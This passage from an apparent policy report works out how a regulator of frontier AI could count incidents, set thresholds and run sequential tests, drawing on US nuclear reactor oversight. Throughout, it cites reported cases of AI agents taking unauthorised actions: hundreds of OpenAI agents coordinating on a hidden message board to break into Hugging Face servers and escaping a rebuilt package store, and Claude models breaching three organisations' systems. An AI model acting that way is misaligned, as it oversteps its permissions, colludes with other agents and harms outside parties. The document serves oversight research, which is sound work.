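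Other measures avoid some of these problems. One is the number of tool calls (single actions such as running a command or opening a web page), which does not depend on how fast the model works. Runs are convenient in testing, where each task has a clear beginning and end, but they are a poor measure for agents that work for days. Agent-hours are still a reasonable common measure if the regulator states how to count helpers and collects tool-call counts as a check.

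Ideally, exposure would include only situations in which the event could happen. In the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, the 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board were among those 198. These tasks were therefore about 47 times as likely as the others to be discussed there.

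A developer that stopped testing its agents on tasks they could not finish would probably report fewer unauthorised actions per agent-hour, even though the agents would behave no better when stuck. Hours spent on those tasks would be a closer measure of exposure to this risk. But developers may not know which tasks those are until afterwards, so they would have to revise the figure.

### What small counts can prove

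If events happen independently at a steady rate, the number in a given amount of exposure follows a Poisson distribution. An analyst can then use an observed count to calculate an exact 95 percent confidence interval for the true average count. The lower limit is the average that would give a 2.5 percent chance of a count at least as high as the one observed, and the upper limit is the average that would give a 2.5 percent chance of a count at least as low.

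| Events | Agent-hours | Events per million agent-hours | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 3 | 1 million | 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| 13 | 1 million | 13 | 6.9 to 22.2 |
| 30 | 10 million | 3 | 2.0 to 4.3 |

Developers B and C each had 3 events, but their true rates could differ by a factor of ten. Ten times the exposure at the same observed rate would narrow the interval enough to make the figure useful.

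When a count is zero, the rule of three gives a quick upper limit on the true average. If the average is λ, the chance of seeing no events is e^(−λ), which falls to 5 percent when λ is about 3. After a quarter with no events, a regulator can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true average is below 3. (The table gives 3.7 because a two-sided interval allows 2.5 percent at each end.) A developer needs three million agent-hours without an event to show, with the same confidence, that its rate is below one per million agent-hours.

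Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes the company's count of three incidents in 141,006 runs. That is 2.1 per 100,000 runs, with a 95 percent interval from 0.4 to 6.2. If Anthropic had found no incidents, the rule of three would still have allowed a true rate of up to 2.1 per 100,000, the same as the rate it found.

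Counts can also show that two rates differ. Developer E had 13 of the 25 events in the running example with one-fifth of the agent-hours. If all five developers had the same rate, each event would have a 0.2 chance of belonging to E, and the chance of E having 13 or more would be

P = Σ C(25, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8²⁵⁻ᵏ, for k from 13 to 25,

where C(25, k) is the number of ways to choose k events from 25. The answer is 0.00037, or about 4 in 10,000. The regulator picked out E after seeing the counts, so it should ask how often any of the five would reach 13. That probability is five times as large, about 18 in 10,000, and still very small.

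Unlike the two-standard-deviation rule, this test can flag one developer out of five, because it takes the size of chance variation from the Poisson distribution instead of estimating it from the five values. The same calculation puts E's rate at 4.3 times that of the other four combined, with a 95 percent interval from 1.8 to 10.4.

If the events are independent, the test shows that E's recorded rate differs from the others. It does not show that E's rate is abnormal, because nobody knows what rate is normal for a frontier developer, and the other four may be unusually low. It also does not show that E is dangerous, since all 13 of E's actions might be minor, such as reading a file outside the assigned folder, while A's two might be break-ins at other companies. E might also have recorded more actions because it looks harder for them.

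### A test that runs between reports

A regulator that waits for quarterly totals detects changes late. Suppose a developer normally has 3 unauthorised actions a quarter and the regulator wants to know if the rate triples to 9. It could wait 13 weeks and flag any count of 7 or more. It would then flag 3.4 percent of quarters by chance at the normal rate, and 79 percent at the tripled rate.

The statistician Abraham Wald developed a faster way to inspect military supplies during the Second World War. His sequential test updates a score as evidence comes in and stops once the score is high or low enough. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of the data if the rate has changed to their probability if it has not.

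Three events a quarter is 3/13 a week, and nine is 9/13. Under the Poisson distribution, the probability of n events in t weeks at a weekly rate r is e^(−rt)(rt)ⁿ/n!. When the higher-rate version of this expression is divided by the lower-rate one, most of it cancels and leaves 3ⁿ × e^(−6t/13). Taking the logarithm gives

score = n × ln 3 − 0.46t

Each event therefore adds about 1.10 to the score, and each week subtracts 0.46. For a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a tripling, Wald's formulas give an alarm threshold of ln(0.80/0.05), or 2.77. If the score falls to ln(0.20/0.95), or −1.56, the test ends and we conclude that the rate has not tripled.

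A regulator could apply the test with a short table:

| Events so far | Alarm if the latest event came within | Test ends without alarm if no further event by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3.4 weeks |
| 1 | – | 5.8 weeks |
| 2 | – | 8.1 weeks |
| 3 | 1.1 weeks | 10.5 weeks |
| 4 | 3.5 weeks | 12.9 weeks |
| 5 | 5.9 weeks | 15.3 weeks |

If the rate has tripled, events arrive at 0.69 a week and the score rises by an average of 0.30 a week. The average score at the end of the test is 0.80 × 2.77 − 0.20 × 1.56, or about 1.9, so Wald's approximation gives an average test length of 6.4 weeks. The approximation ignores how far the last event usually carries the score past the alarm level. An exact calculation gives 7.4 weeks, with false alarms in 3.5 percent of tests and detection in 80 percent. The test is about as reliable as the quarterly rule and takes little more than half the time.

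The test takes an average of 45 to 52 days to detect a tripling. That is shorter than three of the five intervals between Anthropic's release dates in 2025, so a regulator would often detect the change before the next model arrived. It would seldom do so if it kept a separate record for each model. If three models shared the developer's work equally, a test on one of them would take 19 to 22 weeks, longer than any of the five intervals.

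More exposure speeds up the test in direct proportion. A developer with ten million agent-hours and the same event rate would expect 30 events a quarter, and the average detection time would fall to about five days. But tests would also finish ten times as often, which would produce more false alarms. With 3 events a quarter and no real change, a test lasts about six and a half weeks, so monitoring five developers takes about 40 tests a year and produces about two false alarms at the nominal 5 percent. Ten times the exposure would produce about 20 false alarms a year. The regulator could keep the number near two by reducing the chance of a false alarm to 0.5 percent per test, which would raise the alarm level to 5.08 and the average detection time to about nine days.

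The method also assumes that the regulator knows the normal rate, but one quarter with 3 events is weak evidence of that rate. If the developer's true rate had always been 6 a quarter, the test would raise an alarm about 43 percent of the time without any change in safety. The regulator should therefore investigate an alarm before imposing a penalty.

A rate can also triple in the middle of a test, after a quiet period has lowered the score, which delays detection. A common variant, the cumulative sum chart, avoids this delay by never letting the score fall below zero.

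Public health agencies already use such methods. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a network of US health-care organisations that works with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, has used a version of Wald's sequential test to compare weekly counts of particular illnesses after vaccination with the number expected. Factories that make many parts in small batches have a problem closer to model turnover. They use control charts to show when a process has drifted, but no part stays in production long enough for them to set limits for it alone. They therefore plot how far each item is from its part's target, so that successive parts can share one chart.

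### One attack or 700

Every calculation so far depends on counting independent events, but when many AI agents are involved, a single failure can be counted as hundreds. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents used the unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, and it treats the whole attack as one incident.

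The choice matters because the agents influenced one another's decisions to attack. One agent posted working credentials on the board and the next day found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers. After a second agent reproduced the method and posted it, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing and joined. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack quickly took part. A count of 700 would greatly overstate the number of independent failures, and any Poisson interval around it would be far too narrow.

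Organisations already count the same events differently. Anthropic's three incidents involved six runs, four of which affected the same organisation. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) covers all three incidents in one database entry. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, one model took a series of unauthorised actions, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes as one incident.

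Counting by cause instead of by action could overturn the finding about developer E. If ten of its 13 unauthorised actions came from one faulty test set-up, E would have 4 events and the group 16. If all five developers had the same rate, E would have at least 4 of those 16 by chance about 40 percent of the time, so there would be no evidence that E differed. Clusters would also make the sequential test unreliable, because one failure recorded as three actions in the same week would set off the alarm by itself.

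A workable rule is to count one incident for each chain of actions with a common cause, and to record its size separately as the number of agents, systems and days involved. Applying this rule still takes judgement in cases like the Hugging Face attack. In late June, OpenAI's agents took control of Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, and used it to exchange messages. OpenAI took the store offline on 5 July, rebuilt it and resumed its tests. Agents then exploited a different flaw in it to reach the internet. A regulator might count one incident because the behaviour continued, or two because OpenAI had closed the agents' first route. Either count could work if the regulator wrote the rule beforehand and applied it to every developer.

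Counting by cause gives the attack on Hugging Face the same weight as one agent opening one forbidden file. A severity grade can distinguish the two. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of 44 cases, grades each case on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and how much it did to hide this. Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent.

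### Better detection that looks like worse safety

A developer can report only the events it finds. Suppose its agents take 10 unauthorised actions every quarter and its monitoring catches 30 percent of them, so it records 3. If better monitoring raises the share to 90 percent, it records 9. The sequential test would give the same result as if the number of unauthorised actions had tripled, and the regulator would investigate the developer even though only its monitoring had improved.

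METR's catalogue shows how strongly counts can depend on what companies disclose. Of its 24 cases from public sources, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes about its models) and three from an OpenAI blog post. These counts don't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's, or that other companies' agents never do. METR warns that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe cases.

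Anthropic's three incidents also show that a count can change after the quarter has ended. They took place between April and July 2026, but the company found them only when it searched its old records after OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July. At least one occurred in April, so the company's second-quarter count was too low until the search. Counting by date of discovery would put all three in July. Indicators should instead count incidents by date of occurrence and note when and how the developer last searched that period.

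Developers can tell better detection from worse behaviour by running the new monitor over old records. OpenAI did something similar after the Hugging Face attack, when it used what it had learned to make its monitor better at finding the relevant behaviour, then applied its latest monitoring methods to records of earlier training. It found that severe forms of unauthorised communication between agents had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model. Because OpenAI reviewed the run in hindsight, an improvement in monitoring partway through cannot explain that rise.

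This works only if developers keep the records, so a regulator that wants comparable counts has to set a minimum retention period. Developers can also plant known violations among real records, measure the share that the monitor finds, and divide the number of real violations found by that share. If the share rises from 30 to 90 percent while the number found rises from 3 to 9, the estimated total stays at 10. This correction is less reliable for behaviour that nobody thought to plant.

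### A changing mix of uses

A developer's overall rate of unauthorised actions can rise even when the rate for each type of work stays the same. Suppose its agents take 2 unauthorised actions per million agent-hours when they write code and 20 when they test computer security. In one quarter, they spend 950,000 agent-hours on coding and 50,000 on security testing, so the expected total is 2.9 unauthorised actions (1.9 from coding and 1 from security testing). In the next quarter, they spend 700,000 agent-hours on coding and 300,000 on security testing, and the expected total rises to 7.4 (1.4 from coding and 6 from security testing).

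The higher figure means more expected harm, and a regulator concerned with total risk should know about it, but it is misleading as evidence that the developer's safeguards have weakened. To check whether they have, the regulator can multiply each deployment's agent-hours by its usual event rate, add up the results to get an expected count, and compare the actual count with it. If the developer reports 7 events in the second quarter and the expected count is 7.4, the ratio is 0.95 and there is no sign of deterioration.

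The sequential test can use the same correction. Its score becomes

score = n × ln 3 − 2 × the expected number of events so far

If the 3 events expected each quarter are spread evenly over 13 weeks, the last term equals the 0.46 a week in the original formula. When security testing expands, the expected number of events accumulates faster, so the extra events no longer cause an alarm by themselves.

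The correction needs a usual rate for every deployment, and the regulator will have the least evidence for the newest ones. An agent that started work in a new field this month has no record of its own, so the regulator has to use judgement to set its expected number of events.

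## Setting a first threshold without operating history

The NRC has had to oversee a new reactor design, the Westinghouse AP1000, that had almost no operating history. The only AP1000s in the United States are Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia. In an accident, the design cools the reactor with passive systems, which rely on forces such as gravity instead of powered pumps. The agency also had to choose thresholds for emergency drills with poor data or none. Both cases show what a regulator of frontier AI could do before it has a baseline.

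### Two reactors and no industry average

For older reactors, five of the NRC's 17 indicators make up the Mitigating Systems Performance Index. Each covers one safety system, such as emergency power. It measures how often the system's equipment fails or is out of service over three years, compares the result with an industry average, and uses a simplified risk model to convert the difference into a change in core damage frequency. An increase of more than one in a million turns the indicator White.

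Industry analysts and NRC staff concluded that the index would not work for the AP1000. The NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Program Area Evaluations* for 2017 explains that the industry had too few data on passive systems to calculate an average. The AP1000 also has conventional backup systems, but these affect its overall risk so little that many components could fail before the index crossed a threshold.

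Staff then tried to design a replacement based on failures of the valves that the passive systems need. These valves seldom have to operate, so the indicator could change by several orders of magnitude after a few extra tests or an update to the risk model. If a valve has to open four times in three years and fails once, its failure rate is 25 percent. If the operator adds 16 successful tests, the rate falls to 5 percent, although the valve is no better. Staff concluded that such an indicator would be neither reliable nor predictable.

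NRC staff proposed dropping the index for the AP1000 reactor without replacing it, and all four commissioners approved (NRC, *Recommendations for Modifying the Reactor Oversight Process*, 2020). The other 12 indicators stayed. The agency would monitor the safety systems through inspections and its count of safety system failures. Staff expected to need about three years of operating data before they could assess certain further changes.

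Commissioner Magwood had already criticized that failure count in the NRC's *Recommendations for Risk-Informing the Reactor Oversight Process for New Reactors* (2014). He pointed out that most of the failures it records involve active components, such as pumps, so a plant with passive safety systems might report almost no failures, however well or badly its operator maintained it. None of the commissioners answered this objection in their written comments in 2020.

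### How far judgement should fill the gap

The commissioners argued more about qualitative judgement than about the index. The 2014 votes concerned a staff proposal to supplement risk calculations with qualitative factors when grading inspection findings at new reactors. New designs have such low baseline risk that even a serious lapse might add too little for the finding to be graded above Green, and some feared this would gradually erode safety margins.

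All five commissioners rejected the proposal, but they differed on how much judgement to allow. Chairman Macfarlane thought the approach would make oversight more subjective and less predictable, but she joined Commissioner Apostolakis in asking for a structured qualitative assessment of events that the risk models did not cover. Apostolakis gave passive systems and digital controls as examples. Commissioner Ostendorff had supported qualitative criteria in an earlier vote, but now wanted to limit them to cases where risk models were unavailable or unsuitable. Commissioner Magwood saw no compelling case for changing the agency's approach just because the new reactors were safer.

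By 2020 staff were preparing to extend the structured assessment to the AP1000 reactor. Commissioner Caputo voted for the overall plan but warned that staff might rely on this tool "at the expense of more objective quantitative analyses". She wanted the commissioners to approve any significant revision. She also questioned spending inspection hours on backup systems that staff had repeatedly found to have little effect on risk. The other three commissioners raised neither concern.

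An AI regulator would face the same choice but would have to rely much more on judgement. The NRC had risk models and could limit judgement to the gaps in them. No comparable model converts an agent's unauthorised actions into a probability of serious harm.

### What followed at Vogtle

Vogtle 3 entered commercial operation on 31 July 2023 and Vogtle 4 on 29 April 2024, according to Power Magazine. Unit 3 soon crossed the threshold for one of the 12 remaining indicators, which counts scrams that need extra action from the operators and turns White when a reactor has more than one in four quarters. The NRC therefore put Unit 3 under increased oversight for part of 2024. Inspectors completed a follow-up inspection on 20 March 2025 and accepted the operator's explanation and repairs, and the NRC returned the unit to normal oversight.

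The threshold that Unit 3 crossed came from older plants. The NRC had checked it against scram data from 1995 to 2000, when it would have put about 5 percent of the industry in the White band. A complicated scram means much the same in an old reactor as in a new one, so the threshold could carry over to a design with no history. An AI regulator could likewise look for events whose meaning does not depend on the model, such as a break-in at another company.

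Unit 4 shows how a lack of data can look like good performance. The NRC placed it in the highest category for 2023, months before it entered commercial operation. If a regulator acts only when an indicator crosses a threshold, a reactor with almost no record gets the same rating as one with a long, clean record. A newly released AI model would have the same advantage unless the regulator reported "too little data" as a separate result.

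Little has been published about the planned review of the AP1000 arrangements. In her 2020 vote, Chairman Svinicki asked staff to report any lessons from Vogtle in each of the first three annual self-assessments after the units began operating. The NRC's *Calendar Year 2023 Reactor Oversight Process Program Area Evaluations*, which is part of the first of these self-assessments, does not discuss the AP1000. The agency then suspended the annual report for 2024 and 2025 because Congress had ordered a similar review. Aird (2025), *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2024*, and Aird (2026), *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025*, summarise the work that went ahead. Neither memo mentions Vogtle or the AP1000.

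Vogtle 3 completed three years of commercial operation in July 2026, and Vogtle 4 will do so in April 2027. Three years is a reasonable wait for data on reactors that may run for decades. But Claude 3 Opus stayed in service for 22 months, so a regulator that waited three years for data on an AI model would probably get them after the model was withdrawn.

### Emergency drills: a threshold from a rough calculation

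The NRC's indicators for emergency drills also began with little data. In a drill, plant staff must classify the emergency, notify the authorities, and recommend measures to protect the public, such as evacuation. The agency first planned a separate indicator for each task.

The NRC then estimated that a typical plant would have about 60 opportunities a year to practise these tasks: 25 classifications, 25 notifications, 5 recommendations and 5 notifications of those recommendations. The estimate is rough, since the drills and training sessions the NRC lists multiply out to 52 a year. An indicator for recommendations alone would have 10 results over two years, so one mistake would lower the score by 10 points. The NRC decided that 60 opportunities a year were too few for three separate indicators and combined the three into one. The combined indicator covers about 120 opportunities over two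 years, so one mistake lowers the score by less than a point.

The combined figure no longer shows which of the three tasks went wrong. The NRC accepted this because all three depend on the same training, equipment and procedures, and because it wanted to know when to step in and could leave the operator to find the cause.

To set the threshold, staff used inspection reports on exercises held between 1994 and 1997. These reports did not record successes, so staff assumed that each exercise had 10 opportunities and that a task had gone well if the inspectors reported no problem. On those assumptions there were 1,410 opportunities and 51 failures, a success rate of 96 percent. Any mistake that inspectors missed or thought too minor to report would have counted as a success.

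Staff next took the square root of the success rate, got 9.7 percentage points, and used it as the standard deviation. Subtracting it from 96 gave about 87 percent, which they rounded up to 90. The NRC acknowledges that this may not be a mathematically rigorous use of the standard deviation. The method treats a percentage as a count of events, and it gives the same answer for 10 opportunities as for 10,000.

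For a success rate p over n independent opportunities, the standard deviation is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.96 × 0.04/120) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points

The 90 percent threshold is therefore more than three standard deviations below the average, although staff had meant to subtract only one. A plant with the average failure rate would fall below it by chance about 4 times in 10,000. But such a low threshold also slows detection. A plant whose failure rate nearly doubled, from 3.6 to 7 percent, would fall below 90 percent only about 8 percent of the time. A threshold two correctly calculated standard deviations below the average, at 92.4 percent, would catch that plant 33 percent of the time, with a false-alarm rate of about 1 percent.

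Even so, 90 percent may still be a reasonable threshold. The binomial formula assumes that mistakes are independent, but one confused drill can produce several, and plants' results differ for reasons other than chance. Both would make the real spread wider than 1.8 points. Experts from the NRC, the states and industry also judged 90 percent to be a high but fair standard. In practice their judgement set the threshold, and the calculation made it look more precise than it was.

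### Drill participation: a threshold from no data

A plant could score well in drills by sending the same well-rehearsed team every time. The NRC therefore added a second indicator, the share of key emergency staff who had taken part in a drill, exercise or real emergency in the past two years.

The NRC had no historical data on participation. Some operators kept figures, but each used its own standards. NRC staff proposed 80 percent as the White threshold, and industry accepted it. Some NRC inspectors thought it too generous to be meaningful. The two sides agreed to try it in a pilot programme and in the first period of operation, then adjust it if necessary. They set the Yellow threshold at 60 percent, copying the 20-point gap between the White and Yellow thresholds for drill performance. Both numbers are still in force.

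The NRC did revise several other thresholds once better data arrived, even though it had based them on earlier data and risk studies. Plants submitted historical records in January 2000, and the revisions followed two months later, just before the programme took effect everywhere. The NRC lowered the threshold for unplanned power changes from 8 to 6 and raised the one for safety system failures at boiling water reactors from 5 to 6. It also returned the limit on the time that emergency power could be out of service to 2.5 percent, after it had risen to 3.8 percent a year earlier.

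### Borrowing a limit

A regulator without operating history can start from a limit that already exists. For radioactivity and leakage in a reactor's cooling water, the NRC set White at 50 percent of the limit in the plant's operating rules and Yellow at 100 percent. An AI regulator could do the same with a legal requirement or a developer's own commitment. If a developer promises to contain any incident within 48 hours, the indicator could turn White at 24 hours and Yellow at 48.

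A threshold based on an existing limit needs no operating history, and the developer can hardly call it arbitrary. But it may be far from normal performance. The NRC dropped a proposed indicator for leakage from reactor containments partly because plants ran so far below the legal limit that they would rarely have crossed even half of it. If the limits are self-imposed, the developer with the strictest promise also gets the strictest threshold, which gives every developer a reason to promise less.

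Experts have little confidence in thresholds that companies set alone. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that AI companies alone should set thresholds had the lowest average rating, −1.43. The average for governments alone was −0.42. Respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how they are set (1.54). The survey had no question on whether thresholds were a suitable tool, so it may have encouraged respondents to assume that they were.

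### Acting on a single event

For some events, a single occurrence can be the threshold. In January 2025 the NRC introduced an indicator that turns White if a plant loses an essential emergency facility or piece of equipment for more than 168 hours in a row without arranging a substitute. Three such losses in a quarter turn it Yellow. The agency set both thresholds by professional judgement after a pilot.

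The case for a single-event trigger depends on how rare the event is at a well-run developer. Suppose a well-run developer averages 0.1 break-ins at other companies per quarter and a badly run one averages 1. The well-run developer then has about a 10 percent chance of at least one break-in in a quarter, and the badly run one has a 63 percent chance. Seeing at least one therefore multiplies the odds that a developer is badly run by about 6.6. A quarter with no break-ins is weaker evidence that a developer is well run, because a badly run one would still have a 37 percent chance of a clean record.

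This trigger would have applied to OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face, without anyone having to decide how many break-ins are normal or whether to count one attack or 700. Its weakness is that it applies only after harm has occurred and someone has noticed it. The definition must also be precise, since a developer would have good reason to argue that an event fell just outside it. The NRC's definition leaves little room for such arguments because it specifies the facilities, the number of hours and the exceptions. An AI regulator would need similar detail on whose systems the agent reached, what access it gained and whether anyone had authorised it.

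### Using a developer's capability thresholds

Frontier developers already set thresholds in their safety frameworks, which are published policies on severe risks. These frameworks name capabilities that would make a model too dangerous to develop or release without stronger safeguards, such as the ability to give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop frontier models, found in its brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that such capability thresholds were the most common type.

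The brief presents capability thresholds as a compromise between thresholds on computing power and thresholds on risk. The computing power used in training is easy to measure, but a threshold on it can miss a small, dangerous model and catch a large, harmless one. A threshold on risk itself, such as a maximum probability of a given number of deaths, would be the most direct. Aviation regulators can set one because they have long records and understand how aircraft fail. The Frontier Model Forum considers this much harder for AI, which lacks historical data and may fail in new ways. In a public consultation that accompanied the survey by Schuett and colleagues, one respondent objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

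Respondents to this consultation recommended *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), by Koessler and colleagues, more often than any other publication. It proposed that companies use risk thresholds indirectly, to help decide which capabilities are too dangerous, and then base most decisions on those capabilities.

A capability threshold, however, concerns what a model could do, whereas an indicator is meant to show how well a developer controls it. Knowing that a model can find software vulnerabilities does not help a regulator judge whether 13 unauthorised actions in a quarter is abnormal, but that ability does affect how much each action matters. A regulator could therefore use capability thresholds to decide when a stricter indicator threshold applies, or when a developer has to start reporting an indicator.

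This would make the regulator depend on the developer's tests and its willingness to report the results. In the survey, respondents from private companies gave an average score of only 0.5 to the statement that a company should notify an independent public body when it exceeds a capability threshold, compared with 1.33 from other respondents.

### More inspection and no threshold

The NRC's decision on the AP1000 is a precedent for leaving a threshold out. In her vote, Svinicki referred to a larger than normal number of inspectors at Vogtle. Because there are about five frontier developers, a regulator could inspect each of them closely instead of setting a threshold, and so avoid false alarms from an indicator as erratic as the one for AP1000 valves.

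The main objection to leaving out thresholds is that the NRC adopted fixed ones to make its decisions less subjective, and its commissioners were still resisting wider use of judgement in 2014 and 2020. The AP1000 reactors also kept 12 other indicators, while an AI regulator that left out thresholds would start with none. Inspection works better alongside a provisional threshold than in place of one. If the regulator decides against a threshold, it should still collect the counts, because otherwise it will have no more evidence in three years than it has now.

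### Asking experts for a number

When no existing limit fits, a regulator that wants a threshold for ordinary events has to ask people who know the field. NRC staff did this for drill participation by negotiating a number with industry. In a structured expert estimate, experts give more than a single number, and they do so separately from the negotiation.

The regulator first defines the quantity exactly, for example "confirmed unauthorised actions per million agent-hours at a developer whose safeguards work as intended". Each expert then privately gives a best estimate and a range they are 90 percent sure contains the true value. The experts compare their reasons and privately revise their answers, and the regulator combines the revised answers. Keeping the answers private prevents the most senior or confident expert from setting the result.

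Experts often give ranges that are too narrow, so a good procedure also tests them. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that asks experts extra questions whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. It gives more weight to experts whose ranges contain the right answer about as often as they should without being uselessly wide. For frontier AI, the test questions could come from old records. For example, before Anthropic searched its old test runs for break-ins, experts could have estimated how many incidents it would find.

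The people with the most relevant knowledge work for the developers and have an interest in a lenient threshold. Outsiders are more independent but have seen less data. A panel can include both, and the regulator can use the tests, rather than reputation, to decide how much weight to give each member. Even a well-tested panel may share a mistaken assumption, so the regulator should give its answer less weight as real counts come in.

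### A provisional threshold with numbers

Suppose the panel's best estimate is 3 events per million agent-hours, with a 90 percent range from 0.8 to 6.3. A gamma distribution, which describes an uncertain rate that cannot be negative, fits this well. Its two parameters are a = 3 and b = 1 million agent-hours, and its mean is a/b.

The parameters have a simple meaning. The panel's opinion carries as much weight as 3 observed events in 1 million agent-hours. When developers report n events in t million agent-hours, the regulator adds them:

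new a = a + n, and new b = b + t

This follows from Bayes' rule if events occur independently at a steady rate, the same assumption that lies behind the Poisson intervals used earlier.

To set the threshold, the regulator needs the chance of each possible count next quarter. This chance must allow for both luck and the panel's uncertainty about the rate. For a developer with t million agent-hours, the probability of k events is

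C(a + k − 1, k) × (b/(b + t))ᵃ × (t/(b + t))ᵏ

With a = 3, b = 1 and t = 1, the chance of 8 or more events is 5.5 percent and the chance of 9 or more is 3.3 percent. If the regulator wants a false-alarm rate of at most 5 percent, the provisional threshold is 9 events.

If the regulator knew the normal rate was exactly 3, it could use the earlier quarterly rule, which flags any count of 7 or more and would detect a tripled rate in 79 percent of quarters. A rule that allows for uncertainty about the normal rate would detect the tripling in only 54 percent of quarters.

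In the first quarter, developers A to D report 2, 3, 3 and 4 events and stay below the threshold. E reports 13 and crosses it. The panel's distribution gave a count that high a probability of about 4 in 1,000, so the regulator investigates E.

The regulator can now update the norm. A to D had 12 events in 4 million agent-hours, so a becomes 15 and b becomes 5. The mean is still 3, but it is more certain because it is now based on 5 million agent-hours, and the threshold falls from 9 to 7. Including E would raise a to 28, b to 6, the mean to 4.7 and the threshold to 10, so E's bad quarter would loosen the rule for every developer.

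Leaving out every high count, however, would gradually make the norm too strict, because sound developers will sometimes reach the threshold by chance. It is better to leave out E's count until the investigation ends, then include it if the regulator finds no failure in E's safeguards.

The panel's estimate may also be wrong. The next table shows how much this matters when the panel expects 3 events per million agent-hours but the four baseline developers report 24 in 4 million, or 6 per million.

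| Weight of the panel's estimate, in agent-hours | Panel's 90% range | First threshold | Estimated normal rate after 24 events in 4 million agent-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 million | 0.2 to 9.0 | 11 | 5.8 |
| 1 million | 0.8 to 6.3 | 9 | 5.4 |
| 4 million | 1.7 to 4.6 | 8 | 4.5 |

A confident panel gives a stricter threshold at first, but its mistake takes longer to correct. One quarter's data from four developers nearly corrects the least confident panel's estimate, while the most confident panel still pulls the estimate halfway back to 3. This is a reason to prefer a wide range unless the experts have done well on the test questions.

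### Fixing the review in advance

A provisional threshold is only provisional if something forces a review. The regulator should write the rule before it sees any counts, so that neither side can move the threshold to suit a particular developer's result. For the example, the rule could be:

- The review takes place when the baseline developers have logged 4 million agent-hours, or after six months if that comes first.
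- The update uses all confirmed events at developers below the threshold, by date of occurrence. A flagged developer's events stay out until its investigation ends.
- The new threshold is the lowest count that a developer with normal performance would have at most a 5 percent chance of reaching.
- If the baseline developers report 32 or more events in 4 million agent-hours, the regulator reconvenes the panel instead of averaging its estimate with the data.
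- If the regulator misses the review date, the threshold lapses and every developer gets additional inspections until the review is complete.

The panel's original distribution put the chance of 32 or more events at only about 2 percent. A result that far from the estimate suggests that the experts misunderstood the problem or that developers are counting something else, and averaging the two figures would hide either problem.

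The last item addresses the weakness in the AP1000 plan. Svinicki's request depended on an annual report, which the NRC suspended without having to change anything at Vogtle. A threshold that lapses gives the regulator a reason to conduct the review, and developers also have reason to want it because of the extra inspections.

The rule also has to allow for new models, because data from old ones gradually become less relevant. One simple method is to halve both a and b when new models take over most of a developer's agent-hours. After the first update, this would change them from 15 and 5 to 7.5 and 2.5. The estimated rate would stay at 3, but the threshold would rise from 7 to 8 because the estimate would rest on half as much evidence. There are no data yet on whether one-half is the right discount, so it should be open to revision at each review, like the threshold.

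## Choosing a fixed or a moving reference, and when to reset it

A regulator also has to choose a reference to compare an indicator value with. The reference can be a developer's own past, a fixed year, a chosen model or the most advanced models of the day. The same count may look normal against one reference and alarming against another.

### Three views of the 95 percent rule

In March 2000, weeks before the new reactor oversight process took effect at all plants, the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supported the process, but its members took three different positions on the lowest thresholds. The committee's letter to the NRC chairman, *Revised Reactor Oversight Process* (2000), sets out the disagreement.

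Some members thought the thresholds were too lenient to give early warning. If nearly all plants stay below a threshold, most indicators will always be Green and the regulator will learn little from them. These members also expected operators to treat Green as a sign of good performance and lose their incentive to improve.

Others accepted the rule because they considered the industry's overall performance acceptable. They therefore treated the range of current values as the acceptable range and needed the threshold only to identify outliers. They conceded that 95 percent was somewhat arbitrary but thought it good enough to start with.

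A third group thought a common threshold was fundamentally flawed because risk studies had shown that every plant has its own risk profile. These members wanted to set each plant's threshold from its own past values. They argued that a common threshold is too high for plants that usually do well. They also argued that it puts a few plants in White without crediting other features that compensate, which pushes them to improve a number that may not matter. NRC staff agreed that plant-specific thresholds would be ideal but said they could not set them yet.

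The invented developers A to E show what each view would mean for frontier AI. Suppose their counts of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 13 unauthorised actions are their usual rates per quarter. The regulator could apply the provisional threshold of 9 to all five developers, or it could set each developer's threshold at the lowest count that the developer has at most a 5 percent chance of reaching at its usual rate.

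| Developer | Usual events per quarter | Own threshold | Chance of reaching its own threshold if its rate doubles | Chance of reaching 9 if its rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | 21% | 2% |
| B and C | 3 | 7 | 39% | 15% |
| D | 4 | 9 | 41% | 41% |
| E | 13 | 20 | 90% | over 99% |

The members who wanted earlier warning were right about a developer like A. If A's rate doubled, the regulator would almost never notice under the common threshold, but would notice in about one in five quarters under A's own threshold. But E's record is so poor that, under its own threshold, it could report 19 unauthorised actions without a response. At its usual rate, E would reach the common threshold in 90 percent of quarters and its own in only 4 percent.

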